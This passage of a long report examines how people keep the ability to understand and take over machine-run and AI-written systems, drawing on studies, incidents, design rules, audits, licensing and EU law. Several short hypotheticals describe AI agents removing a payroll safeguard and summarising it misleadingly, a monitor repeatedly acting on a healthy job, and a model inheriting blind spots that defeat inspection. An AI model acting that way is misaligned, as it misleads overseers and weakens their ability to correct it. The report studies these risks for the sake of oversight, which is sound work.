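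A circuit breaker can also make a market fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. One explanation is that investors who saw prices approaching the limit rushed to sell while they still could.

What the breaker measures also matters. A limit on Knight's own trading could have stopped it, but a market-wide breaker would not have, because the index barely moved that day. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the company had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. At that average rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

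Such a limit suits trading because a stockbroker can stop with little harm beyond lost business and annoyed customers. It would suit a power company much less, because cutting the supply is the harm the company wants to prevent. A 15-minute halt is useful only if people can find the fault in that time, or know that they can't and keep the system switched off.

### Learning a new library with AI

Whether people can find a fault depends partly on how they learned the work. Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants, argued that people lose skills they don't use. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers who work with AI acquire the skills in the first place.

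The researchers recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other parts of the program ran. They then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about beforehand.

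The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. That gap is about three quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group (Cohen's d = 0.74), which is fairly large. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a slightly wider gap than 4.15 points implies.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

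The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most when they take over from a failed system. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. If so, better AI may make the problem worse, since its users will run into fewer errors.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
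|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. This is encouraging, but the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable and might have done well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

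The experiment probably understates the effect of agents, which can finish a task without the user asking a series of questions. Only 16 of the 25 people whose AI sessions the researchers could watch asked the assistant to write code. But the quiz came right after a single short session, so it can't show what the developers would have known after a month of using Trio at work, with or without AI.

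Employers can't easily tell from everyday results how their staff would cope if automation failed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap could not be attributed to AI. Telling people not to use AI isn't enough either. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of participants used it anyway.

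### Extending a program that an agent wrote

Someone who takes over a program usually has to change it as well as understand it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested both in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build zic-zac-zoe, a version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the program or adapt the examples themselves.

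The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 multiple-choice questions about their own program and could see only the snippets of it in the questions.

| What the questions asked | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your program? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
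| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Overall, the students with the agent did much worse, with an effect size above 0.8. When asked to tell their own code from an imitation, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. That may not matter much in an emergency, when an engineer can open the file. It is more worrying that they were worse at explaining what a part of the code was for, even though they could see it. But the two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably closest to what a repair requires. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy.

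The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their programs, including a reset button and a new way to win. This time everyone had only the chatbot. The students who had used the agent scored about four percentage points higher than the others, though their scores should have been lower if weaker understanding made programs harder to change. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anywhere from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

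Balepur and colleagues attribute this result to two effects that roughly cancel out. They estimate that starting from a more complete program gained the students who had used the agent about 18 points, while understanding the program less well lost them about 20. Other differences between the groups added about six points, though this could be due to chance. The three estimates add up to the four points observed.

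This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the comprehension results. The researchers could randomly assign tools but not understanding, so students who understood their code better may also have been better programmers in ways that the short test of background skill didn't capture. An employer might also favor an agent that gets the first version done sooner and leaves people just as able to extend the program.

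The trade-off looks worse when the program is large or the person taking it over has little time. The rules of Zic-zac-zoe took little more than 100 lines of JavaScript, so a student who had understood none of the code could still read the whole file within the 20 minutes. Nobody could read OpenAI's million-line repository in that time, or read through the code of Knight's trading system while it was losing $10 million a minute.

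A manager choosing who should be on call would also learn little from the finished programs built with the agent. With the chatbot, students with stronger web-programming skills built better games. With the agent, nearly everyone's game scored highly, whatever their background, but the more skilled students still understood their code better. The seven students who reviewed the agent's edits one file at a time also showed better understanding, averaging 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through without explicitly accepting them. Even the students who reviewed each file scored lower on average than those who used the chatbot, who averaged about 84%.

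Students who had used the agent rated their understanding lower, and self-ratings broadly matched scores. The students still preferred the agent. One wondered what the point was of learning all this "when the AI can build it out for you".

### When agents can do the repairs

The student has a point, and it also applies to repairs. An agent that can write a program can often fix it, and it can read thousands of unfamiliar lines in the time an engineer takes to find the right file. Both experiments used models that are now far out of date. A strong agent with access to Knight's eight servers might have noticed within a minute or two that one was different. It makes sense to call an agent first for most everyday faults, and a company that refused would keep its customers waiting needlessly.

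This stops working when the agent itself is the fault. On the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, a monitor kept trying to repair a job that wasn't broken. Someone had to recognise that the job was healthy and stop the repairs, because better repairs would not have helped. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that a monitor should not have so much authority that one wrong result immediately triggers harmful action. Knight's engineers made a similar mistake when they removed the software that worked, and an agent with the same wrong idea could have removed it faster.

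A second agent can check the first, but it may share the first one's misunderstanding, as related models often do. The problem is more serious in companies that use AI to develop AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in research code can carry over into the model that the code trains, where it may be impossible to detect and hard to remove. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in the code that trains its successor, and the successor learns to overlook that kind of mistake. Asking the successor to inspect the code would then give the company false reassurance.

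Agents can also be unavailable. Suppose a company's repair agent is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and its main program has a serious fault once a month. If the outages and faults are unrelated, a fault will occur while the agent is down only about once in 80 years.

The calculation fails when one event disables both. The attackers in Ukraine wiped computers and cut off backup power, and the ransomware at Hydro spread across much of the company. An agent that ran on those computers, or reached the plant through them, would have failed too. A second agent from another supplier would help if only the first supplier had failed, but it would need the same network to reach the machines.

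Sometimes people will have to switch the agent off on purpose. Hydro cut its own connections to stop the ransomware spreading. After the Ukrainian attack, SANS and E-ISAC advised defenders to prepare to disconnect whole sections of their networks, block automated control and rely on manual operation alone. If a company thinks an intruder may be giving instructions to an agent that can operate the switches, it has to disconnect the agent. The people left in charge then have to know how to run the equipment themselves, or at least stop it without hurting anyone.

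People may not need to know very much to take over when automation fails. To restore power, the Ukrainian crews had to know which switches to close and in what order, and be able to reach them. They did not have to understand the malware or repair the control system. Few of Ocado's staff could have taken over from the robotic grid at Andover in that way, however well they understood it, because nobody could walk to the groceries.

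## Design rules that keep machine-run systems readable

Owners of warehouses and programs who want people to be able to take over, as the Ukrainian crews did, need to plan for it early, because it is hard to add aisles to a finished grid or explanations to a million lines of unread code. The table lists nine rules that would help. Most are still proposals, or are based on accidents and on studies of slightly different problems.

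| Rule | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A specification that people read and software checks against the code | Writing and approving requirements | Proposed; some teams do parts of it |
| A map of the system and a log of decisions | Upkeep and extra tokens | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| Small changes with one purpose | More changes to handle | Partly tested, in studies of code review |
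| A human view on demand | Checking that the view is accurate | Tested once, with 16 developers |
| Safe entry for people | Stopped production | Proposed; accidents support it |
| Labels and layouts that people can read without the software | Space and speed | Proposed; an accident supports it |
| Local manual controls | Equipment and upkeep | Worked in a real attack |
| Rehearsed manual running | Staff time and lost output | Proposed, in government advice |
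| Stock records that survive a system failure | Regular copying | Proposed |

### A specification that people read

People who stop reading most of the code need a shorter, accurate description of it. In specification-led development, they first agree on what the program must do, and agents then write code to match. Any later change in behaviour starts with a change to the specification. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a version in which each part of the design refers back to a numbered requirement, independent agents check the code, and a person signs off the result.

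Numbering the requirements lets software do some of the checking. Suppose requirement 14 of a payroll program is that part-time staff earn holiday pay on the hours they work. It is linked to a test that pays an invented employee for 60 hours and checks the holiday pay. Software runs the test on every proposed change and blocks any change that fails. It can also reject a requirement that has no test. Behaviour that nobody asked for, such as a new way of rounding, is harder to catch because no requirement covers it. The team could find some of it by running the old and new versions on last month's payroll and having a person look into every difference.

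As at StrongDM, the agent that writes the code must not control the tests. People must also write or approve each requirement before the code exists, to avoid the problem with Symphony's specification.

Nguyen and Nguyen cite research in which agents did much worse work without a rigorous specification. That is a good reason to write one, but it doesn't show that people who read only the specification understand the program well enough to oversee it. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 75% of respondents rated deciding how to check a task before giving it to an agent as effective. This is opinion based on experience, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

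### A map and a record of decisions

A specification describes what a program does, but an engineer tracing a fault also needs to know where to look. Ustynov proposes a file called `CODEMAP.md` that lists the program's main parts and their locations, which functions call which others, and how data moves between them, without including the code itself. OpenAI's guide to its documents is similar, but for written material.

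Such a map may not help agents much. Ustynov cites an ETH Zurich study of files that give agents background on a project. AI-written files lowered the agents' success rate by about 3%, while human-curated files raised it by about 4%. Both kinds increased token use by more than 20%. Ustynov has not tested his own map, and the ETH study measured how well agents worked, so neither source shows whether a map would help people understand the program. Software can check that every file on a map exists, but a person still has to notice when a description is out of date.

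The reasons behind a program are even easier to lose. A participant in Lyu and colleagues' study said that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth. He has to ask a developer why code is the way it is, and "the model has no way to ask". A decision log would record what the team chose, what it rejected and why. Each entry takes ten minutes to write and could save days later. For the payroll program, an entry might explain that part-time staff have a separate calculation because a standard working week gave the wrong holiday pay for people with irregular hours.

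People will forget to write some things down, so some teams tell their agents to stop and ask a person when they need a fact that isn't in the records. Of the survey's respondents, 83.5% rated this effective. The person's answer can then go into the log so the next agent doesn't have to ask.

### Small changes with one purpose

A repository can automatically reject any change above a certain size. The Cisco study supports a limit of about 400 lines, and the agents that Yang and colleagues tested also missed more bugs in large pull requests. Neither study tested whether a limit improves people's understanding, so the evidence for the rule is indirect.

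Limiting each change to one purpose may be more useful than limiting its size. Splitting a 2,000-line change into five doesn't reduce the reading, and it can make the overall design harder to see. Lyu and colleagues' participants complained that agents changed more than they had asked for. If a change to the holiday-pay rule also tidies the login page and renames forty variables, a reviewer has to read all of it to find the few lines that matter. If each change has one purpose, the team can decide which ones need a person's full attention.

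Some of Lyu and colleagues' participants would check even earlier, while the developer is still deciding what to ask for. A misunderstanding takes a minute to correct in the request and much longer to find in the code that follows.

### Views made on demand

Another option is to store information in whatever form suits machines and produce a version for people when someone needs it. This takes little extra work because nobody has to maintain a second copy. Ustynov favours this approach and suggests, for example, that notes on changes could have one form for agents and another for people. He also warns that the tools for it are immature.

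A view, however, is only as trustworthy as whatever produces it. When a simple converter restores the line breaks in compressed Java, anyone can check the result by compressing it again and comparing it with the original. A summary written by an AI model cannot be checked this way. Suppose an agent treats a payroll program's rule against paying the same person twice as redundant and removes it. When asked for a summary, the agent might report, without trying to hide anything, that it "simplified the payment checks". A manager who read only the summary would approve the change. A second model might make the same mistake, as related models often do.

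A team can reduce the risk by using ordinary software for the parts of a view that don't need judgement, such as which files changed and which functions call them. Each sentence in a model's summary could link to the lines of code it describes. The team could also occasionally plant a harmful change and check whether the summary mentions it, although this takes engineers' time and catches only the kinds of omission they thought to test for.

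### A graph of what the agent changed

Vibe-GUIDE, which Chou and colleagues tested in September 2026, shows a live map of a program as a graph next to the chat window. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the project and divides it into about eight parts by function. The tool shows each part as a card and connects the cards with labeled arrows, such as "feeds into". Cards blink while the coding agent works on the files behind them, and the changed ones stay highlighted until the developer's next request. Clicking a card or an arrow opens an explanation.

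The researchers gave 16 developers a copy of Python-Markdown, a program that turns Markdown into web pages. Half of them, chosen at random, had the graph, and the rest had only the chat. Everyone used the agent to add numbered boxes with cross-references, then turn the boxes into panels whose numbering restarted at each heading, and finally combine the panels with the table of contents. They had 15 minutes for each task. Afterwards they answered questions about the program for about 20 minutes, with the interface still open but no help from the agent.

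| Median result | With graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on features they had added (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Questions on a feature they had not changed (out of 5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First task | 10.1 min | 9.5 min |
| Second task | 10.3 min | 14.5 min |
| Third task | 9.6 min | 11.9 min |

Every developer completed every task, so the graph made no difference to whether the code passed its tests. Both groups got little more than a third of the marks on features they had just added. Of the 44 points each group earned, the graph group got 37 for explaining how parts worked together, and the chat group got 27. The chat group got more for knowing exactly where code was. Knowing how the parts are connected is probably more useful for oversight, because a search can find a file in seconds.

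The clearest difference was in speed. People with only the chat slowed down after the first task, while those with the graph kept about the same pace. The graph group may have remembered more about the program, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and with eight people in each group the difference could easily fail to replicate. Several developers said they had pasted the instructions straight into the agent, which required no understanding of the program.

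People also made limited use of the graph to check changes. In 19 updates, the graph marked the parts that had changed, but people looked at a marked part before their next request only nine times. All eight people admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. The graph showed where the agent had made a change but not why. One developer wanted to write tests that the agent couldn't see.

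Like any view that a model produces, the graph can be wrong or inconsistent. Chou and colleagues did not measure how often it was wrong or how much it varied, and a developer who reopens a project may find its parts named or divided differently. The whole project has to fit into one request to the model, and even a large program would have to be shown on about eight cards. A model also marked the comprehension answers, and no human marked them for comparison.

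### Code that a team can throw away

Lyu and colleagues use the term "regenerative software" for the idea of keeping a program's specification and tests and having an agent rewrite the code whenever it needs updating. If an agent could quickly replace a tangled program, nobody would need to understand it.

The main objection is that a working program contains many decisions that nobody wrote down. Suppose the payroll specification leaves 200 small questions open, such as which month's pay includes a night shift that starts on the 31st. If each new version settles 5% of them differently, ten answers change every time. The tests cover only what is in the specification, so they miss these changes, and staff would be the first to notice, when their pay was different.

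Suppliers also update the model, and Lyu and colleagues' participants found that an update could alter how their systems behaved even when the participants had changed nothing. The same specification might produce somewhat different programs in March and June. And if the AI service is down when the program fails, the team has code that nobody understands and no way to replace it.

Throwaway code makes sense for something like a weekly sales chart, where a mistake is easy to see and does little harm. For payroll, a team would at least have to run the new version beside the old one for a month or two and explain every difference. To do that properly, the team would need much of the understanding that throwaway code was supposed to make unnecessary.

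### A payroll repository before and after

Suppose four engineers look after a payroll program that agents write. The agents propose 40 changes a week, averaging 600 lines each, or 24,000 lines in total. Together the engineers have 20 hours a week for reading, and at 450 lines an hour they can read 9,000 lines. About 6,000 of the proposed lines affect people's pay, but they are scattered through changes that also do other things. If the engineers read the changes in the order they arrive, they will miss about 3,750 of those 6,000 lines.

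The team then limits each change to 400 lines and requires changes to pay calculations to be submitted separately from other code. The same code now arrives in at least 60 changes. The engineers read as much as before, but they now read all 6,000 lines that affect pay before those lines go in. This takes 13 hours and 20 minutes and leaves time for 3,000 other lines.

The rules have their own costs, here at £60 an hour.

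| Rule | Extra work each week | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 12 requirements at 15 minutes each | £180 |
| Map and decision log | 12 entries at 10 minutes each, plus 20% on a £1,000 token bill | £320 |
| Small changes | 20 more changes to open and merge, at 6 minutes each | £120 |
| Views on demand | One hour comparing summaries with the code | £60 |
| Practice at finding faults without AI | 13 hours a year for each engineer | £60 |

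The total is £740 a week, or about £38,500 a year. The reading speed comes from the Cisco study and the 20% from the ETH study, but the other figures are invented.

Suppose a new tax rule causes wrong payments for part-time staff. Two engineers might spend three days working out why the program treats those staff separately. If the team has followed the design rules, requirement 14 and its log entry lead them to the answer in half a day. That saves 40 hours, worth £2,400, so the team would need 16 such faults a year to recover the cost of the rules in engineers' time alone. The rules make financial sense only if they also prevent expensive mistakes. If they prevented one every two years, that mistake would have to be worth about £77,000 to the company for the rules to break even. A month of wrong pay might do far more harm than that to the staff, but the company may leave out harm it doesn't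 have to pay for when it works out whether the rules are worthwhile.

### Rules for warehouses, mines and factories

People first need to be able to enter a physical site safely. A worker should be able to switch off the machines in one area, lock the switch and keep the key, so that neither a controller nor the software can restart them. The two Western Australian workers who walked up to stopped driverless trucks had no such protection when the trucks moved off. A lock costs little, but each entry stops production in that area. Smaller areas reduce the lost production but require more switches.

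People also need to find their way without the software. A few signs at the unmarked junction might have warned the water-cart driver who collided with a driverless truck. Similarly, a warehouse can have a large printed number on every bin and storage position, beside the code that the robots read. These numbers are cheap to add, whereas keeping similar goods together so that a person can guess where they are gives up the space and speed that the robots' arrangement was meant to gain.

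Printed numbers are useful only with a list of what is in each bin. Suppose a warehouse holds 200,000 bins and its robots move 4,000 an hour. If the system saves a copy of the stock record every 15 minutes, up to 1,000 bins, or one in 200, may have moved since the last copy. With a nightly copy, up to 96,000 may have moved. The copy has to be on a computer that doesn't depend on the warehouse network, in a format that opens without the warehouse software. A full paper list would run to 4,000 pages at 50 bins a page, so paper makes sense only for a small part of the stock, such as medicines. Even a perfect list is little use if nobody can reach the bins, as at Andover.

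Manual controls should be close to the machines and work without the network. For a bulldozer, a stop control like the one at Wilpinjong is enough. A cold store also needs a way to keep the cooling running by hand, because the food would spoil without it.

Staff then have to practise. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a joint guide with the United States and other allies, advises operators of essential services to prepare to disconnect their most important control systems from every other network and keep working. It warns that this will mean using manual processes, possibly for a long time. Operators should first decide how much they must still supply to customers such as the military and emergency services. A food warehouse could likewise plan to fill orders by hand only for hospitals and care homes, which would take far fewer people than normal service.

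The guide gives an example plan for a fictional electricity company. The company first blocks staff who connect from home, then remote access from its own offices, then all links between office and control networks. It then cuts the less important links to other utilities, and finally everything else. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step, much as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers.

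The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss a shared dependency. A control room might work when the company disconnects it from the internet but lock everyone out when the office network also goes down, because that network checks the passwords. Operators should also keep a paper copy of the isolation plan. The directorate's guide acknowledges that this takes time and money but doesn't estimate how much.

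The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, started its own programme under the same name in May 2026. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), it asks operators to document their systems, back up important files and practise changing to manual systems in case isolation fails. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency had begun piloting its first assessments of whether operators could work in isolation. The results would be more useful than further advice because they could show how often plans that look sound on paper fail.

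### Manual controls in the American electricity grid

After the attack on Ukraine, several US senators wanted to know whether American electricity companies should bring back some older equipment. The *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* report (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2019) notes that the attack could have been worse, and that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American operators did. The bill proposed a two-year pilot in which national laboratories would work with volunteer companies. It allowed $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports.

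The trade magazine Electrical Contractor described the plan as a test of "retro" technologies, including analogue and physical controls. An attacker cannot reprogram a hand-operated switch over a network, and an engineer standing beside it can see whether it is open without relying on a screen. Utility Dive reported that the Senate passed the bill in June 2019 as part of a larger defence bill. It became law in the defence act for 2020.

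The work that followed mostly covered topics other than analogue controls. The Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) describes work by people from 35 organisations, including 20 new categories of weakness in control systems, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, and model designs for parts of the grid. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists much the same results. Neither includes a trial of analogue controls, so they don't show how well such controls would protect a modern grid or what they would cost.

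The group also wrote a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which the department published in June 2022. Industrial Cyber's *New DOE CIE Strategy builds cybersecurity practices into design life cycle* explains that designers can choose manual controls or restrict what digital ones can do. The aim is to limit the physical damage an attacker can do after getting in.

*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) applies the strategy to automatic control. In a typical system, a sensor measures something such as the pressure in a tank, a controller compares it with a target, and a valve opens or closes to correct any difference. An attacker can falsify the measurement, rewrite the controller's program or send the valve a false command. Lampe and Gold advise engineers to consider how high the pressure could rise, what the valve can do about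 it and how much the tank can withstand. A spring-loaded relief valve that opens at a safe pressure would protect the tank against all three kinds of attack. A mechanical gauge beside it would let a worker check the number on the screen.

Unlike a relief valve, a manual switch needs someone to operate it. Suppose a power company has to reconnect 60 substations by hand, and a crew takes an hour to reach and switch each one. Ten crews would restore the supply in six hours. If the company had cut its crews to three because it normally switched everything remotely, the same job would take 20 hours.

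## Audits, licences and laws that require human understanding

Design rules can make a machine-run system understandable, but they can't ensure that anyone understands it. A team can keep an excellent decision log that nobody reads. Bodkin and colleagues, whose repository study found reviewers writing fewer comments per line of code, therefore propose a "comprehension audit", in which independent auditors would pick a piece of an AI company's research and ask the people responsible to explain it. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back everything that depends on the work until they could.

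Audits of AI companies normally examine the models or the company's procedures. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are both certified under the ISO 42001 standard. The certification shows that they have processes for managing AI, but not whether their engineers understand what the agents have built.

### How a comprehension audit works

The auditors examine a "contribution", a piece of work with one purpose, such as a new dataset, a change to how the company trains its models, or an experiment and its conclusions. It may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

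Suppose a team uses agents to build a filter that removes faulty examples from training data. The auditors have already spent about two weeks learning how the company works, and they follow its code changes and planned releases. They may pick the filter at random or because something looks wrong, such as a very large change that drew no comments. They then read the code, test results and decision records without telling the team. If these show that people understood the work, the auditors can write a short report and skip the meeting, unless they picked the filter at random.

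The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which must take place before anyone has time to catch up on what they don't know. If the company delays the meeting beyond a set limit, the work pauses until it takes place.

The meeting might last up to 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination of a thesis. The team may use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyse them or suggest answers. The auditors might ask why the filter drops very long examples, what it does with an empty file and which other programs rely on it. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person in the room must be able to answer each important question adequately. Anyone who learned an answer after approving the work must say so, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

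How much they have to understand depends on the subject.

| Depth | What it covers | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, the code's behaviour, the team's decisions | Why does the filter run before duplicates are removed? |
| Familiarity | Findings and analysis of results | How did the filter affect test scores? |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models | Why did the new model get better at arithmetic? |

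For the last kind of question, people don't need to know more than the rest of the field does, which may be very little.

The team can pass, fail, or pass on condition that it fixes a less important gap by a deadline. A single critical gap means failure. The company must then pause every release that depends on the filter, including releases for its own staff, and put an executive in charge of closing the gap. A unit that keeps failing loses the right to release anything and must withdraw the affected versions. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal.

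A team can pass with imperfect work. In one of the paper's two invented cases, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because its members can explain what they put off. In the other, a team describes its design well but fails on a follow-up question.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample, so they need to know how large it should be. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, one picked at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the wanted chance, *d*, and solving for *n* gives

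*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up.

If a quarter of the work would fail, auditors who want a 99% chance of finding a failure need 17 audits (ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 = 16.01, rounded up). If only 5% would fail, they need 90 (ln 0.01 / ln 0.95 = 89.8, rounded up). Bodkin and colleagues give the same figures.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
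|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that the auditors choose at random and that the results are independent, meaning one failure doesn't make another more likely. Suppose a company has four equal teams and all the work of one team would fail. Seventeen audits spread at random across the company would almost certainly find the problem. If the auditors picked one team at random and did all 17 audits there, they would have only a 25% chance of finding it.

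The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17.

A company can pass 17 random audits and still have work that would fail one. If 5% of its work would fail, there is a 42% chance that all 17 audits would pass. If only one of its 1,000 contributions is dangerous, the sample has a 1.7% chance of including it. Random audits are good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, which is their main purpose, but auditors have to follow warning signs to find a single dangerous piece of work.

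### Objections to the audits

No company has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that their grading rules need testing. They propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, in which failing an audit would not stop a release. The pilot would take auditors about 1,000 hours and company staff about 150, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit. The company's engineers would lose little time, but the auditors need to be as expert as the people they question, and few people with that expertise work outside the companies.

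If the pilot found no gaps, that could mean that staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect ignorance. The researchers admit that they couldn't tell which from their pilot. They might be able to if the auditors also questioned some engineers about projects they had never worked on, because those engineers should fail if the audits detect ignorance.

To keep developers from cramming for the audit meeting, the researchers rely on short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and records from the time of approval. A developer could still have an agent prepare a briefing on every piece of work, in case the auditors chose it. But a developer who had studied the briefings well enough to handle unexpected questions would have gained much of the understanding the audits are meant to encourage. Even rare audits might encourage this understanding. In a 1996 experiment that the paper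 cites, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to trust automation blindly.

Another worry is that engineers would become scapegoats. The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that contributors are supposed to understand their own work, that the team answers together, and that the company may not punish anyone for a failure. That last rule could be hard to enforce when one team has delayed a release the whole company was waiting for. The engineers may also have failed because a manager gave them 10,000 lines of code to approve and no time to read them.

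Competition is the most serious threat to the scheme. A company that pauses a release while its rivals carry on is like the accounting-software firm that is alone in keeping its code readable. The researchers hope that independent auditors and published results will discourage companies from weakening the tests. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, although neither promise includes testing what staff understand. They concede that a law that applied to every competitor would work better. It would also help if the company couldn't choose its auditors, who might otherwise go easy on a client to keep its business.

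### Licences for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already test people's understanding by law. *Part 55* of the US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, requires anyone who operates the controls of a commercial nuclear reactor to hold a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, except trainees under supervision. Applicants must pass a written examination and an operating test. Before that, they must have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator of its control room. Someone who fails can reapply after two months, then after another six, and after that only every two years.

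FindLaw's *Written examination* lists questions on emergency systems and the physics of heat and fluids as well as operating procedures. An operator who had only memorised which button to press would struggle with them.

Operators must also keep their knowledge up to date. FindLaw lists a retraining programme of no more than two years, a further written examination and an annual operating test. The licence conditions in eCFR require operators who have spent too little time on shift to work at least 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before they return to normal duty. This is close to what Bainbridge recommended for people whose skills fade while a machine does the work.

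Pilots face similar tests. For each task, the US aviation regulator's standards set out what an applicant must know, which risks they must manage and what they must do in the aircraft. An examiner questions the applicant and then watches them fly. Private pilots normally need a review with an instructor every two years, and can't carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days.

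Licences like these would be less useful for agent-written software because the software changes so fast. A reactor works much the same way from year to year. OpenAI's repository took in about 1,500 pull requests in its first five months, so an examination at the start would have been a poor guide to what the engineers understood at the end. A comprehension audit avoids this problem by testing people on a specific piece of recent work. Bodkin and colleagues add that reactors and aircraft rest on well-understood principles, while nobody fully understands how advanced AI models work.

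The nuclear regulator has also begun to relax its rules for plants that don't need people to keep them safe. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes Part 53, an optional set of rules that took effect on 29 April 2026. If a plant's design can deal with accidents without human action, its operators can work under a general licence. Perkins Coie explains that these operators replace the individually licensed operators of older plants. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), this reduces the need for site-specific licences.

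A software company could likewise argue that its tests and AI reviewers make human understanding unnecessary. But a reactor's owner first has to show that the design is safe without people. Bodkin and colleagues would similarly keep human oversight of AI research until somebody makes a strong case that the work is safe without it, which they argue nobody has yet done.

### What the EU AI Act requires

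European law mostly regulates the machine and its maker instead of examining the person in charge. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's current wording on human oversight. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
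- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on AI
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its decisions
- stop it in a safe state

This describes oversight well, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that they understand the system. A supplier can provide clear instructions and a stop button without knowing whether the user's staff will learn from the instructions or be willing to press the button. Another article requires companies that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't set an examination. The Act also includes a general duty on staff training, which the European Union amended in July 2026 to make clear that companies need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". By contrast, a reactor operator's employer must ensure that the operator meets a specific standard.

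The EU AI Act can class a system as high-risk because of what people use it for. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, names critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control among the areas on the Act's list. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system used in one of these areas can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment.

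None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Most systems already on sale by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

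### What the Machinery Regulation requires

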